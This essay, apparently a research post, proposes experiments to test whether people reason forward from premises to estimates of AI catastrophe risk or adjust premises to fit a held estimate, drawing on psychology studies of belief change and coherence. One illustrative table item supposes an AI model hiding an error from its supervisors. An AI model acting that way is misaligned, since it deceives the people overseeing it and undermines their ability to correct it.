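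Suppose a participant puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Later in the session, the experimenter shows her a sheet on which she seems to have written 30%, asks her to confirm it, and then asks about her premises. The sheet contains no claim about AI, so it gives her much less information about the premises than an essay or an expert panel would. If she then rates alignment as harder than a control group does, her supposed conclusion has changed her premises.

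The changed number may still affect the premises a little, because people have reason to trust their earlier selves. A participant might think, "If I wrote 30%, I must have had the recent incidents in mind," and revise a premise to match. That would be a fairly sensible backward inference, since the number seems to be a record of thinking she has forgotten. But what she remembers about the incidents is evidence, and the sheet has prompted her to recall it selectively. Asking some participants only to confirm the number, and others to explain it, would show how much of the effect depends on finding reasons. Given the 2018 result, most of the effect could depend on that.

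The experiment can also fail because participants notice the change. A person who has thought about AI risk for years will know that she didn't write 30%, and may also guess what the experiment is about. The people who don't notice are likely to be those with the weakest opinions, so analysing only them would exaggerate how easily estimates change premises in general. The experimenter should compare everyone who received a false answer with everyone who received a true one, including those who noticed the change. Some participants will notice but accept the false answer to avoid an awkward conversation. Since only their stated estimate has changed, and not their belief, their unchanged premises are not evidence about the direction of their reasoning. Asking for the estimate again in private would identify some of these cases.

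False feedback also needs an ethical justification that the other methods mostly don't. The experimenter deceives people about their own minds, and the effect may last for at least a week. An estimate of AI risk can affect what someone studies, where they work and how frightened they are. Lowering the estimate by deception is no better than raising it, because a person might give up work they would otherwise have thought important.

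Telling participants the truth afterwards is necessary but may not be enough. Engel and Glöckner cite research showing that people hold on to theories an experimenter has induced in them. Stark and Milyavsky describe experiments in which generating the opposite explanation weakened such beliefs. The experimenter should therefore show each participant her original answer, ask her to explain why she gave it, and check a week later that the false answer no longer influences her. Before participants agree to take part, the experimenter should tell them that some information in the study may be inaccurate. They should be able to withdraw their data once they learn which information was false. The experimenter should also exclude anyone whose estimate other people rely on, such as a government adviser.

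The experiment could be run without deception, because many people's honest answers vary, as Carlsmith's do. An experimenter could ask people for an estimate on several days, wait a month, and then remind each person of either their highest or their lowest answer, chosen at random. The sheet would be truthful as long as it described the number as one of several answers. Estimates would shift less than with a false number, and the method would be useless for people who always give the same figure. But it avoids most of the ethical problem and seems the better place to start.

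### Changing the order of cases and questions

Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), varied the order in which professional philosophers and other people judged moral dilemmas. In one pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander intervenes. In one version he can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the other he can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. Most people find pushing worse, but they tend to judge the two acts more alike if they consider pushing first.

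After judging the dilemmas, the philosophers said whether they accepted certain general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, on which it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. Their answers depended on the order in which they had seen the cases. Their judgements of the cases seem to have influenced whether they accepted the principle, though many philosophers would cite the principle as their reason for judging the cases differently. Their expertise didn't prevent this, even though they had met these dilemmas many times before.

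Everyone in such an experiment sees the same material, so neither group has evidence that the other lacks. For AI risk, participants could read about the large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and about past predictions of technological disaster that did not come true. Half would read about the mammals first. All would then estimate the probability of catastrophe, and after that the probabilities of premises that neither text mentions, such as that firms will have strong incentives to build dangerous systems.

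If the order changes both the estimate and those premises, backward inference is one explanation. Another is that the first text puts people in a gloomy or cheerful mood that affects every later answer. An unrelated question helps distinguish the two. If people who read about extinct mammals first also become more pessimistic about earthquakes, mood is the more likely explanation. If the order doesn't change the estimate, the experiment hasn't tested backward inference.

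The order of the questions can be changed too. One group gives the total first and then the premises, and the other group does the reverse. Suppose the typical person in the total-first group says 10%, while the typical person in the premises-first group gives premises that multiply to 4%. If the total-first group's premises then multiply to 7%, stating a total has raised them. If the premises-first group then gives a total of 6%, working through the premises has lowered it. Both can happen in the same study, and the sizes of the two shifts indicate which influence is stronger. (The experimenter should calculate a product for each person before comparing groups, because medians don't multiply.)

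This design is inexpensive, easy to repeat and involves no deception, but it tests only the effect of *stating* an estimate, not the effect of already holding one. Someone who has firmly believed in a 50% estimate for years will have it in mind during the premise questions whether or not she is asked for it first, so her premises will look the same in either group even if she has fitted them to her total. A person with no settled view may also make the answers agree just to avoid looking careless. Asking the two sets of questions a day apart would reduce that pressure.

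### Changing the answer format

The wording of a probability question can change the answer more than any argument seems to. In a public survey connected with FRI's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction reportedly fell by a factor of 750,000, from 5% to 1 in 15 million, when the format changed. The new format apparently asked for odds rather than percentages and gave examples of low probabilities, so it isn't clear which change mattered more.

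If a format effect of this size also occurs for AI risk, an experimenter could use it to test whether people fit their premises to the estimate they have just given. Half the participants would give their catastrophe estimate as a percentage and half as odds, and then everyone would give the premises as percentages. Six premises that multiply to 5% average about 61% each, while six that multiply to 1 in 15 million average about 6%. If people do fit their premises to their estimate, the two groups' premises should differ greatly.

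More likely, the premises would hardly move. That would not refute backward inference, because the format may have changed only how people express a vague feeling that extinction is unlikely. Someone might write "5%" in one survey and "1 in 15 million" in the other without believing anything different. The experimenter therefore needs a measure of belief that doesn't depend on the format, such as whether participants think an AI catastrophe is more likely than a nuclear war, or how they would divide a fixed sum between preventing each. The format has changed what people think only if those answers differ between the groups.

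A change in the premises would also need checking, because people who have just been thinking about numbers like 1 in 15 million may give smaller numbers to whatever comes next. If they also give lower answers to an unrelated question, such as the chance that a new restaurant closes within a year, the cause is a general tendency to give smaller numbers.

*Anchors*, numbers that people see before giving their own, are easier to control. The AI questions in the 2022 tournament came with a list of seven earlier forecasts, four of which were 5%. One participant, who put the risk of extinction at 22%, suspected that others had treated the higher published figures as the highest they could respectably give. Such an anchor is partly evidence, because it shows what informed people think. Anyone who recognises one of the figures as Carlsmith's may also remember the premises he used to reach it.

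An arbitrary number avoids this. Participants could watch a wheel stop at 2 or 60, say whether the chance of catastrophe is above or below that percentage, and then give their own estimate. The number is unrelated to AI, so any effect it has on the estimate carries no information about the risk. But the more clearly participants see that the number is arbitrary, the more likely they are to ignore it, or to abandon the estimate it led them to once they start thinking about the premises.

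## Changing a premise and watching the conclusion

In 1960, the psychologist William McGuire gave students a questionnaire with the parts of several syllogisms scattered through it. The premises of one were roughly that the health authority would ban any recreation that seriously endangered health, and that pollution would make swimming at the local beaches dangerous. Its conclusion was that the authority would ban swimming there. The students later read messages that argued for a premise, such as the claim about pollution, without mentioning the conclusion. Their belief in the conclusion rose along with their belief in the premise.

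McGuire changed students' belief in the premises, and their belief in the conclusions rose, as only forward inference predicts. But it rose by less than their new belief in the premises required. McGuire attributed the shortfall to inertia.

### How far a conclusion should move

Nobody can call a change too small without a prediction to compare it with. McGuire's syllogism contains one route to its conclusion, but the authority might also ban swimming because of strong currents. Wyer and Albarracin (2005), in *Belief formation, organization, and change*, describe how Robert Wyer and Lee Goldberg allowed for such other routes in 1970:

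P(C) = P(C given A) × P(A) + P(C given not-A) × P(not-A)

C is the conclusion and A is the premise. The first term covers the cases where the premise is true, and the second covers the cases where it is false. A premise product like Carlsmith's leaves out the second term, because it assumes that the conclusion can't be true if a premise is false. If new evidence changes only the belief in A, the formula gives

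change in P(C) = change in P(A) × [P(C given A) − P(C given not-A)]

Suppose a student thinks a ban is 80% likely if the water is polluted and 30% likely if it isn't. If a message makes her 20 points more confident that the water is polluted, she should become 10 points more confident of a ban (0.20 × (0.80 − 0.30)). Someone who ignored the 30% chance of a ban without pollution would expect a 16-point rise (0.20 × 0.80) and would mistake the difference for inertia in her beliefs.

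Wyer (1970), in *Quantitative prediction of belief and opinion change*, tested the formula on 49 undergraduates with nine invented situations. The first part of each description made an event seem unlikely, and the second made it seem more likely. After each part, the students estimated the probability of that event and of a related one. Their belief in the related event changed about as much as the formula predicted, and the formula did better than McGuire's model.

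In a later experiment, 54 undergraduates read how common a certain gene was and how often people without the gene had some attribute, then judged whether a hypothetical person had that attribute. Wyer reports in *Functional measurement methodology applied to a subjective probability model of cognitive functioning* that belief in the gene and belief in its effects combined roughly by multiplication, so the effect of changing one depended on the other. Wyer and Albarracin report that, across several such studies, the formula is typically accurate to within 5 percentage points without any constants fitted to the data.

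People can therefore reason forward quite accurately when an experimenter tells them about a gene they have never heard of. But they had no earlier opinion to defend and no friends who cared about the answer. Long arguments may also be harder. In *The Proposition-Probability Model of Argument Structure and Message Acceptance*, Areni proposes that people fail to account for how uncertainty accumulates along a chain of claims, so they accept the conclusion more readily than their own beliefs about the steps would justify. The hypothesis is about advertising, but a six-premise argument about AI would be a good test of it.

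An error of 5 points is also too large for many catastrophe estimates. An estimate of 0.1% could double or halve without the change showing on a scale with steps of 10%. The experimenter should measure changes as ratios instead. If catastrophe requires a premise, and the probability of that premise goes from 50% to 70%, the estimate should become 1.4 times as large, whether it started at 30% or 0.1%.

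### What the new numbers would mean

Suppose a man gives a 50% chance that alignment is difficult, a 60% chance of catastrophe if it is, and no chance of catastrophe if it isn't. His estimate of catastrophe is then 30%. He later reads a technical report in which several promising alignment methods fail, and he raises the chance that alignment is difficult to 70%. According to the formula, his new estimate should be 42%.

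| His new estimate | His new probability of catastrophe if alignment is difficult | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 60% | Forward inference |
| 36% | 60% | Forward inference with inertia |
| 36% | 51% | Partial protection of the old estimate |
| 30% | 43% | Full protection of the old estimate |
| 30% | 60% | The estimate doesn't depend on this premise |

An estimate of 36% reflects half the predicted change, and it has two quite different explanations. The experimenter can distinguish them only by asking about the other premise again. If the respondent still puts that premise at 60%, his numbers are inconsistent, though he may raise his estimate to 42% later. If he now puts it at 51%, his numbers are consistent, because he has become more optimistic about that premise and this offsets half the predicted increase. A group average of 36% is even more ambiguous, since half the group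 could have moved to 42% while the other half stayed at 30%.

When someone accepts evidence about one premise and changes another so that the total stays where it was, their answers show a *compensation pattern*. It is the mark of a protected conclusion. The 60% was already the probability of catastrophe *assuming* that alignment is difficult, so learning that this assumption is probably true gives him no reason to lower it. (The report might contain something else that does, such as a description of a good safeguard.)

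The pattern looks different in someone who defends a high estimate against good news. Suppose the report describes alignment methods that work, and a woman with the same starting numbers lowers the chance that alignment is difficult from 50% to 30%. Her estimate should fall to 18%. To stay at 30%, she has to become certain that difficult alignment would end in catastrophe. If she lowers the chance to 20%, even certainty isn't enough, and she needs a new route, such as terrorists using an obedient AI, with at least a 12.5% chance of causing catastrophe if alignment is easy. A person who defends a low estimate doesn't face this limit, because a probability can always be made smaller. An experimenter who asks only about the original premises will therefore detect this protection of conclusions in optimists more often than in pessimists.

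Asking the questions can also change people's answers. McGuire predicted that people asked about related beliefs close together would notice inconsistencies and remove them, and he called this the *Socratic effect*. Wyer and Albarracin describe a 1972 experiment in which students answered the same questions twice, a week apart, and were more consistent the second time. A 1976 experiment found this improvement only when the first questionnaire asked for the conclusion before the premises. Students who started with the premises were consistent straight away. One explanation is that people find it easier to adjust a conclusion to their premises than the reverse, which would favour forward inference. Another study found the effect among Western participants but not Asian ones, so it may not be universal.

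A premise experiment on AI risk therefore needs a control group that answers every question twice without reading the report. Another group should think about the premise without receiving evidence on it. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* covers a study in which thinking about the reasons for a choice made people's decisions in moral dilemmas more sensitive to moral norms, although the experimenters did not control which reasons participants considered. If thinking about alignment raises estimates as much as reading the report does, the report's evidence has had no additional effect.

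A report on failed safety methods might also raise people's estimates just by alarming them. The experimenter could give some participants an equally alarming text about a topic they think has little bearing on catastrophe, such as AI replacing office workers. If their estimates rise just as much, alarm is a better explanation than inference.

### How people keep a conclusion

In the compensation example, the man gives up part of a claim of the form "if alignment is difficult, catastrophe will follow". People seem to find conditional claims easy to give up. Elio and Pelletier (1997), in *Belief Change as Propositional Update*, gave participants a conditional sentence, a plain statement, and the conclusion that follows from the two, then told them the conclusion was false. The participants had to give up one of the two sentences, and they gave up the conditional more readily. They had no stake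 in the matter and were reasoning backward from information they had good grounds to accept. Someone who is certain that there will be no catastrophe, and then learns that alignment is difficult, faces the same problem and may well give up the conditional too.

A conclusion can also affect how carefully people check the argument for it. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard found that people judged syllogisms by both their logic and the believability of their conclusions, and that believability mattered more when the argument was invalid. One explanation, which *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* (1992) calls selective scrutiny, is that people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. A rival explanation is that they misunderstand what it means for a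 conclusion to follow necessarily.

If people also scrutinize arguments about AI selectively, a pessimist will accept a weak report on failed alignment methods that an optimist would criticize, and the reverse will be true for a weak report on successful methods. An experimenter who used only bad news would then wrongly conclude that only pessimists reason forward. Giving half of each camp good news and the other half bad news would avoid this mistake.

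In other experiments, researchers removed a premise after people had used it. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) had participants read case studies about firefighters. Some read cases suggesting that people who take risks make better firefighters, and others read cases suggesting the opposite. The experimenters then told participants that the cases were made up. Participants still tended to believe whatever their cases had suggested, and more strongly if they had written an explanation for it. Psychologists call this *belief perseverance*.

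An explanation could have this effect by giving the belief a new premise. If someone reasons that a bold firefighter enters a burning building sooner, that premise is just as plausible after the cases turn out to be fictitious, so the belief no longer rests on them. That isn't necessarily irrational, but a person who had read the opposite cases would have thought of an equally good explanation for the opposite belief, and anyone who realises this should trust their own explanation less.

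The same could happen in the AI example. Suppose the man moves from 30% to 42%, and the experimenter tells him that the researchers have withdrawn the report because of an error. His probability that alignment is difficult goes back to 50%, but his estimate of catastrophe falls only to 38%. For his numbers to be consistent, the chance of catastrophe if alignment is difficult must be 76%. If he gives that figure, he probably worked out a new explanation while he believed the report. If he still says 60%, he has kept part of the conclusion without anything to support it.

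Perseverance can also occur without backward inference. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald argued in 1968 that how much a message persuades people does not depend closely on how well they remember its arguments. A researcher could have calculated a 30% chance of catastrophe from careful premises ten years ago and forgotten most of them since. Refuting one of those premises today might not change her estimate at all, even though she reached it by reasoning forward.

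People can also keep a conclusion by deciding that the evidence against it is irrelevant. Friesen, Campbell and Kay (2015) gave supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage supposed facts that favoured or opposed their position. People on both sides who read unwelcome facts were more inclined to call the issue a matter of moral opinion rather than fact. Some of them may have held their view on moral grounds all along and mentioned this only when the facts went against them. But people who read welcome facts had been just as likely to hold moral views beforehand, and they gave the facts more weight.

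In Wyer and Goldberg's formula, this retreat makes the two conditional probabilities equal. The man now agrees that there is a 70% chance that alignment is difficult, but says that catastrophe is 30% likely whether it is or not:

0.70 × 30% + 0.30 × 30% = 30%

He might explain that the outcome really depends on whether humanity is wise enough, which no technical report can test. A pessimist whose premise has just failed can similarly retreat to the claim that a sufficiently clever AI would hide its intentions from any test. Either claim could be true and could have been part of the person's thinking for years. The experimenter should therefore ask for both conditional probabilities before showing anyone the evidence, so that nobody can quietly decide afterward that a premise they had relied on is irrelevant.

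### Whether reasons do anything at all

A more radical possibility is that reasons rarely change people's minds on questions they care about. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, asked people to choose between two options in a moral dilemma. They then read reasons for the option they had chosen, reasons for the other option, or both, and chose again. Reading only opposing reasons made participants more likely to switch than reading only supporting ones, but the effect was small and most kept their original choice. Participants also rated the reasons for their own side as better.

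This fits a protected conclusion, but it also fits people who reasoned forward before the experiment began. Someone who picked an option because she found the reasons for it convincing will rate those reasons highly. If she had already thought of the opposing reasons, reading them again gives her nothing new. An experimenter can avoid this second problem by trying to change a premise with evidence participants haven't seen, and can check that it worked by asking whether their belief in the premise changed.

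*Moral dumbfounding* is the best-known case for thinking that people's reasons don't produce their conclusions. In the standard example, a brother and sister have sex once, in secret and with contraception, and neither is harmed. Many people say this is wrong, and still say so after an interviewer has answered every reason they can give. Psychologists such as Jonathan Haidt concluded that intuition produces most moral judgments and that people usually look for reasons afterwards.

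Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) argue in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* that people who seem dumbfounded may have reasons. A person can doubt that the siblings will really be unharmed, despite what the story says, or can object that they took a serious risk and were lucky. The interviewer thinks he has removed the premise about harm, but the participant never gave it up. The same thing can easily happen with AI risk. A pessimist who is told to suppose that alignment is solved may still put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, and the experimenter may conclude that the estimate doesn't depend on alignment. But the pessimist may not believe that anyone could know alignment had been solved.

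A moral judgment can also be basic in a way that a probability can't. A person may reasonably believe that incest is wrong without having any further reason. But nobody thinks it self-evident that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20%, so that figure has to be based on something, even if only trust in the person who suggested it. Dumbfounding, or being unable to give reasons for a judgment one still holds, would therefore be more worrying in a catastrophe estimate than in a moral principle.

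Studies over longer periods disagree. Rehren (2020) followed several kinds of moral judgment over time and found that reasons could not easily explain why people changed their minds. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, found that teaching students philosophy did change their opinions on controversial questions. They attribute this to students relying less on intuition, so instruction may have changed how much weight students gave to reasons, as well as which reasons they knew. Similarly, a single report might change hardly anyone's catastrophe estimate, while a course that taught people to build estimates from premises might make every later report more effective.

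### Asking people what would change their minds

*Double crux* is a method for resolving disagreements that the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation in California, teaches in its workshops. Two people who disagree each look for a crux by asking, "If this premise were false, would I change my mind?" They compare answers until they find a premise that is a crux for both and that they disagree about. Then they argue about that premise, or look for evidence on it, instead of debating the original conclusion.

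In terms of the formula, a premise is a crux for someone if their two conditional probabilities are far apart. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist disagree about whether alignment is difficult:

| | Alignment is difficult | Catastrophe if it is | Catastrophe if it isn't | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 10% | 60% | 1% | 7% |
| Pessimist | 80% | 60% | 5% | 49% |

If both put the chance that alignment is difficult at 50%, the optimist's estimate of catastrophe would move to about 31% and the pessimist's to about 33%. Nearly all of their disagreement depends on that premise, so it is an excellent double crux if their conditional probabilities are right.

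To answer the crux question, people change a premise in their imagination. This is quick, and nobody has to design a misleading or incomplete report. FRI's forecasters answered a more careful version of the question when they gave conditional forecasts. But a sincere answer can be wrong in either direction. The optimist may believe that she would go to 31% because she imagines the premise changing and nothing else. When real evidence arrives, she has time to think of safeguards that hadn't occurred to her. The participants in the firefighter experiment would presumably have said beforehand that they would drop their belief if the cases turned out to be fiction.

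A sincere "no" can also mislead when someone has two reasons to expect catastrophe, each sufficient by itself. For example, she may believe that alignment is difficult and that terrorists will get hold of powerful AI. If either premise were false, she would still have the other, so she truthfully says that neither is a crux. But her estimate depends entirely on the two premises, and to discover this the questioner has to ask what she would think if both were false.

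People also have social reasons to answer "yes". In a community that admires open-mindedness, naming a crux makes a good impression and carries no risk until someone tests it. The answer might even come from backward inference, if a person first decides how far they will let the estimate move and then picks a conditional probability to match.

Double crux is still useful, because it produces a prediction that an experimenter can check. If someone says in advance that a certain finding would raise their estimate by 12 points, and the finding raises it by 6, the estimate moved half as far as predicted. Collecting this fraction for many people would show how far to trust such predictions. It would be especially interesting to see whether the people who argue about AI risk most often, and have the most practice naming cruxes, predict their own changes better than everyone else.

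### An audience that moved

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the case that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including the idea that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

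The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, which gives a better idea of how far people moved, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them, and the other 54 stayed in the same range. People who had heard little about the subject moved most:

| Previous familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
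|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

An hour of argument can move catastrophe estimates, at least among people who choose to attend such a talk. They were an unusual audience. AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question in a 2023 survey, but the talk's audience was also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which fixes one premise in advance and probably pushed their answers up.

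The survey had no questions about any other premises. Someone who went from 50% to 70% might have learned that alignment is harder than she thought, which would be forward inference. She might equally have adopted a confident speaker's conclusion on trust, felt frightened, or sensed which answer the organisers hoped for. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the social pressure and note that anonymous answers only reduce it. There was no comparison group, only about half the audience completed both surveys, and the speaker is one of the authors.

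People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they actually changed their beliefs. The added confidence does suggest that the talk did more than confuse people, but someone who adopts a conclusion because a persuasive man believes it may also become more confident.

The pattern across familiarity groups is just as hard to interpret. If people reason forward, arguments they already know should move them less, and experts know most of the arguments. But experts might also move less because they are better at protecting their estimates. McGuire found in the 1960s that people who had met one attack on a belief were better at resisting later attacks, even when the later arguments were different. The downward movement among experts comes from two people, so it needs no explanation yet.

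Before the talk, the familiarity groups gave similar estimates, but in Field's survey, people who knew more about AI safety tended to be more concerned. The Harvard audience had all chosen to hear about extinction, so unworried people who know little about AI may not have attended. Field's short reading passages had no clear effect, while the talk did. However, the talk was longer, had a live speaker, and had no control group, whose estimates might also have changed.

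A repeat of the event could test forward inference with little extra effort. Half of the audience, chosen at random, would hear only the argument that alignment is difficult, and the other half only the argument that companies have strong incentives to build dangerous systems. Before and after the talk, everyone would rate both premises and give both conditional probabilities for each. If the alignment group changed their ratings of the alignment premise but not the incentives premise, and raised their catastrophe estimates by roughly the amount their earlier answers implied, the talk would have persuaded them through its argument. If both groups became equally pessimistic about both premises, the argument would explain little of the change.

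## Recording how an estimate forms

The direction of reasoning is easier to see while a view is still forming. Psychologists have recorded people's ratings at that stage, mostly in experiments that used invented lawsuits.

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, had 54 students judge a libel case. In the case, a software company called Quest sues Jack Smith, a dissatisfied investor who posted a negative message about it online soon before it went bankrupt. The two sides disagree on six points. Some are factual, such as whether the message caused the bankruptcy and whether Smith acted out of spite. Others concern law and policy, such as whether the Internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't.

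Before they had heard of Quest, the students rated disguised versions of the arguments, about other companies and other investors, on a scale from −5 to 5. They rated the real arguments after giving a verdict. Thirty of them also did so in between, when the experimenters had told them to hold off deciding until another judge had ruled on a related case. (The other judge then turned out not to be ruling after all.)

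Holyoak and Simon separately analysed the six students who switched sides between their first leaning and their verdict. The other 48 split almost evenly, 26 for Quest and 22 for Smith, yet three-quarters of them rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Average support for Quest's position rose from 0.37 before the case to 1.42 afterwards among students who sided with Quest, and fell from −0.20 to −1.56 among those who sided with Smith. Nearly all of that change had happened by the interim ratings, so the students weren't only adjusting their reasons after reaching a verdict.

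The correlations changed even more. Of the 21 pairs among the six points and the verdict, only two had a significant positive correlation before the case, and 20 did afterwards. A researcher who surveyed these students only at the end would have the same problem as with the invented survey of AI opinions. The earlier ratings help a great deal, because a general outlook that the students brought with them should have produced correlations from the start. Purely forward reasoning doesn't fit well either, because adding up six unrelated ratings to reach a verdict would leave the ratings unrelated.

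One earlier answer did predict the verdict. Students who later sided with Quest already tended to think that the law should regulate communication over the Internet (1.96, compared with −1.09 for those who later sided with Smith). Some of them may have reasoned forward from that opinion to a leaning, then backward from the leaning to the other points.

### Changing one fact about the investor

In another experiment, Holyoak and Simon gave 32 students a version in which Smith had a history of honest, constructive criticism, and 32 others a version in which he had a history of harming and libelling companies. In the first group, 28% decided for Quest, compared with 78% in the second. The groups disagreed about Smith's motive, but their ratings of the other points diverged too. Average support for Quest on those points started about the same in both groups (0.01 and −0.27) but ended at −0.71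 in the first and 0.93 in the second.

Some of this could be forward reasoning, because a record of dishonesty is a decent reason to doubt that Smith's message was well founded. The differences were clearest on such points, while those on free speech and the newspaper comparison were small enough to be chance. Holyoak and Simon tested for forward reasoning by fitting statistical models in which Smith's character directly affected the credibility of several arguments. These fitted worse than a model in which his character affected the judgment of his motive, that judgment affected the verdict, and the verdict affected everything else. This gives their view some support, though a better fit can't rule out every other explanation.

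To look for more distant effects, they had the same students judge a dispute over bonuses at an Internet company, in which the newspaper and telephone comparisons came up again. Smith's character in the first case affected whether students credited the second company's profits to its staff or its new computers, a question unrelated to Smith. The correlation was about 0.25, but the chain of six influences in the fitted model predicts only 0.04, so luck or some other influence probably contributed.

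A version for AI risk would need a fact that bears on only one premise. Half the participants could read that the head of a fictional AI company once misled regulators, which is relevant to whether the company would release a dangerous system but not to how hard its alignment problem is technically. If they also rate the alignment problem as harder than the other participants do, a leaning toward catastrophe is a plausible explanation, unless the story just put them in a gloomier mood.

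### A network that settles

Holyoak and Simon explain the shifts with a *constraint-satisfaction* model, a simulation that searches for a set of beliefs that fit together. Each argument and verdict is a node, and its *activation* represents how far the person accepts it. Positive links connect arguments to the verdict they support, and negative links connect rivals. Influence runs both ways along every link, so favouring a verdict makes the person accept its supporting arguments more, just as strong arguments make them accept the verdict more.

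The program updates the nodes over and over. In the usual version of the rule, a node with positive net input changes like this:

net input = sum of (link weight × activation of the linked node)

new activation = old activation × (1 − decay) + net input × (1 − old activation)

Take a node for "alignment is difficult" with an activation of 0.20. A link of 0.10 connects it to "catastrophe is likely", which stands at 0.50, and a link of −0.10 connects it to "alignment is manageable", at 0.10. The net input is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. With a decay of 0.05, the new activation is

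0.20 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.222

The premise's activation has risen slightly because the conclusion had the higher activation, and on the next update the premise will support the conclusion slightly more. After many updates, one side has high activations, the other has low ones, and the numbers hardly change.

Holyoak and Simon's simulated student began with very weak opinions and a slightly stronger dislike of Internet regulation. After 50 cycles on the case, the verdict for Smith reached 0.92 out of 1, and the student accepted all of Smith's arguments and rejected all of Quest's. The network simulating the student updates partly at random, so Quest wins in other runs.

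Holyoak and Simon chose the links themselves, and they present the simulation only as proof that such a process *could* produce the shifts. If something like it happens when people think about AI, two readers with nearly identical first impressions and no motive to prefer a high or low estimate could end up at 2% and 60%, each confident and with a full set of supporting premises.

### Leanings that nobody asked for

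Asking people for a preliminary leaning might itself commit them to a side. Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, therefore asked half of a new group for their leaning before the interim ratings and half after, and the order made no difference. In two further experiments, students read the case without knowing that they would have to decide anything. Some had to memorize the arguments, some expected to explain them to another student, and some expected to hear more about the case later.

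The table shows the gap in average support for Quest between students who eventually sided with Quest and those who sided with Smith.

| Task while reading | Before the case | Interim | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare to judge, but wait | 0.80 | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| Memorize the arguments | 0.77 | 2.18 | 2.67 |
| Judge, explain or hear more later (three groups combined) | 0.32 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

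Another 25 students rated the disguised arguments twice without seeing the case. Their ratings did not become more coherent, so repetition alone doesn't produce the effect.

Asking for premises before an estimate may not keep the premises independent of it. Someone who reads a book on AI risk out of curiosity may have made her views on alignment, incentives and institutions fit together before anyone asks her for a number.

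These experiments group students by the verdict they chose, which leaves some doubt about whether leaning toward a verdict changed their ratings. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* (Simon, Snow and Read, 2004) provides the best evidence that it can. In one study, assigning participants a verdict strongly affected how they evaluated the evidence. In another, when participants changed their preferred verdict, their view of the facts changed to match.

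General beliefs can shift as well. Read, Snow and Simon (2003), in *Constraint Satisfaction Processes in Social Reasoning*, gave 334 people a murder case that included an eyewitness. Participants rated both the eyewitness's identification and whether people are generally accurate when they identify someone they have seen once or twice before. Across the case, both kinds of rating moved toward the participant's verdict, the general beliefs less strongly. But when 183 other people predicted whether a young couple would stay together, only their interpretation of the couple's behaviour shifted, not their general beliefs about relationships. Perhaps people have firmer opinions about relationships than about eyewitnesses. If so, someone's view of how companies usually treat safety warnings would be more stable if they had worked at one.

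### Measuring distortion one item at a time

Before-and-after ratings show how far a person's views moved over a whole case. In *The distortion of information during decisions*, Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996) tracked people during a decision to see how a leaning affected their interpretation of each new piece of evidence. People interpreted new information in favour of whichever option they currently preferred, even if they had begun with no preference. This bias was larger than the one that appears after a decision, when people justify their choice.

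In studies of this kind, participants rate each item as it arrives and then name the option they are leaning toward, called the leader. A control group rates the same items under conditions that prevent a leader from forming. *Information distortion* is the difference between a participant's rating and the control group's average, counted as positive when it favours the leader.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is above or below 10%. She rates each item of evidence from 1 (strongly favours "below") to 9 (strongly favours "above"). Each person in the control group rates just one item, so that earlier items can't lead them to favour one answer.

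| Item | Leader beforehand | Her rating | Control average | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An alignment method fails a test | None | 7 | 6.8 | Not counted |
| A regulator gains the power to halt training | Above | 4 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Companies increase their safety budgets | Above | 5 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| A model hides an error from its supervisors | Above | 7 | 6.6 | 0.4 |
| A new method passes every test for a year | Above | 2 | 2.3 | −0.3 |
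| A company delays a product without explanation | Below | 4 | 4.9 | 0.9 |

The fifth item changes her mind, so for the sixth a rating lower than the control average counts as positive. Her average distortion is

(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.9) / 5 = 0.54

Studies have found values above and below that. *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences* cites an average of 0.43 points among people choosing between two real wines and 1.37 among salespeople choosing between two hypothetical restaurants, both on nine-point scales.

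Even distortions of half a point add up. Suppose a reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 60%, or odds of 1.5, and then reads five items that on balance should leave the estimate unchanged. If he overstates each item's support for catastrophe by a factor of 1.2, his odds grow by a factor of about 2.5 and he ends at 79%. A more hopeful reader who starts at 40% and makes the same mistake in the other direction ends at 21%. The two started 20 percentage points apart and are now 58 apart, after reading the same balanced evidence.

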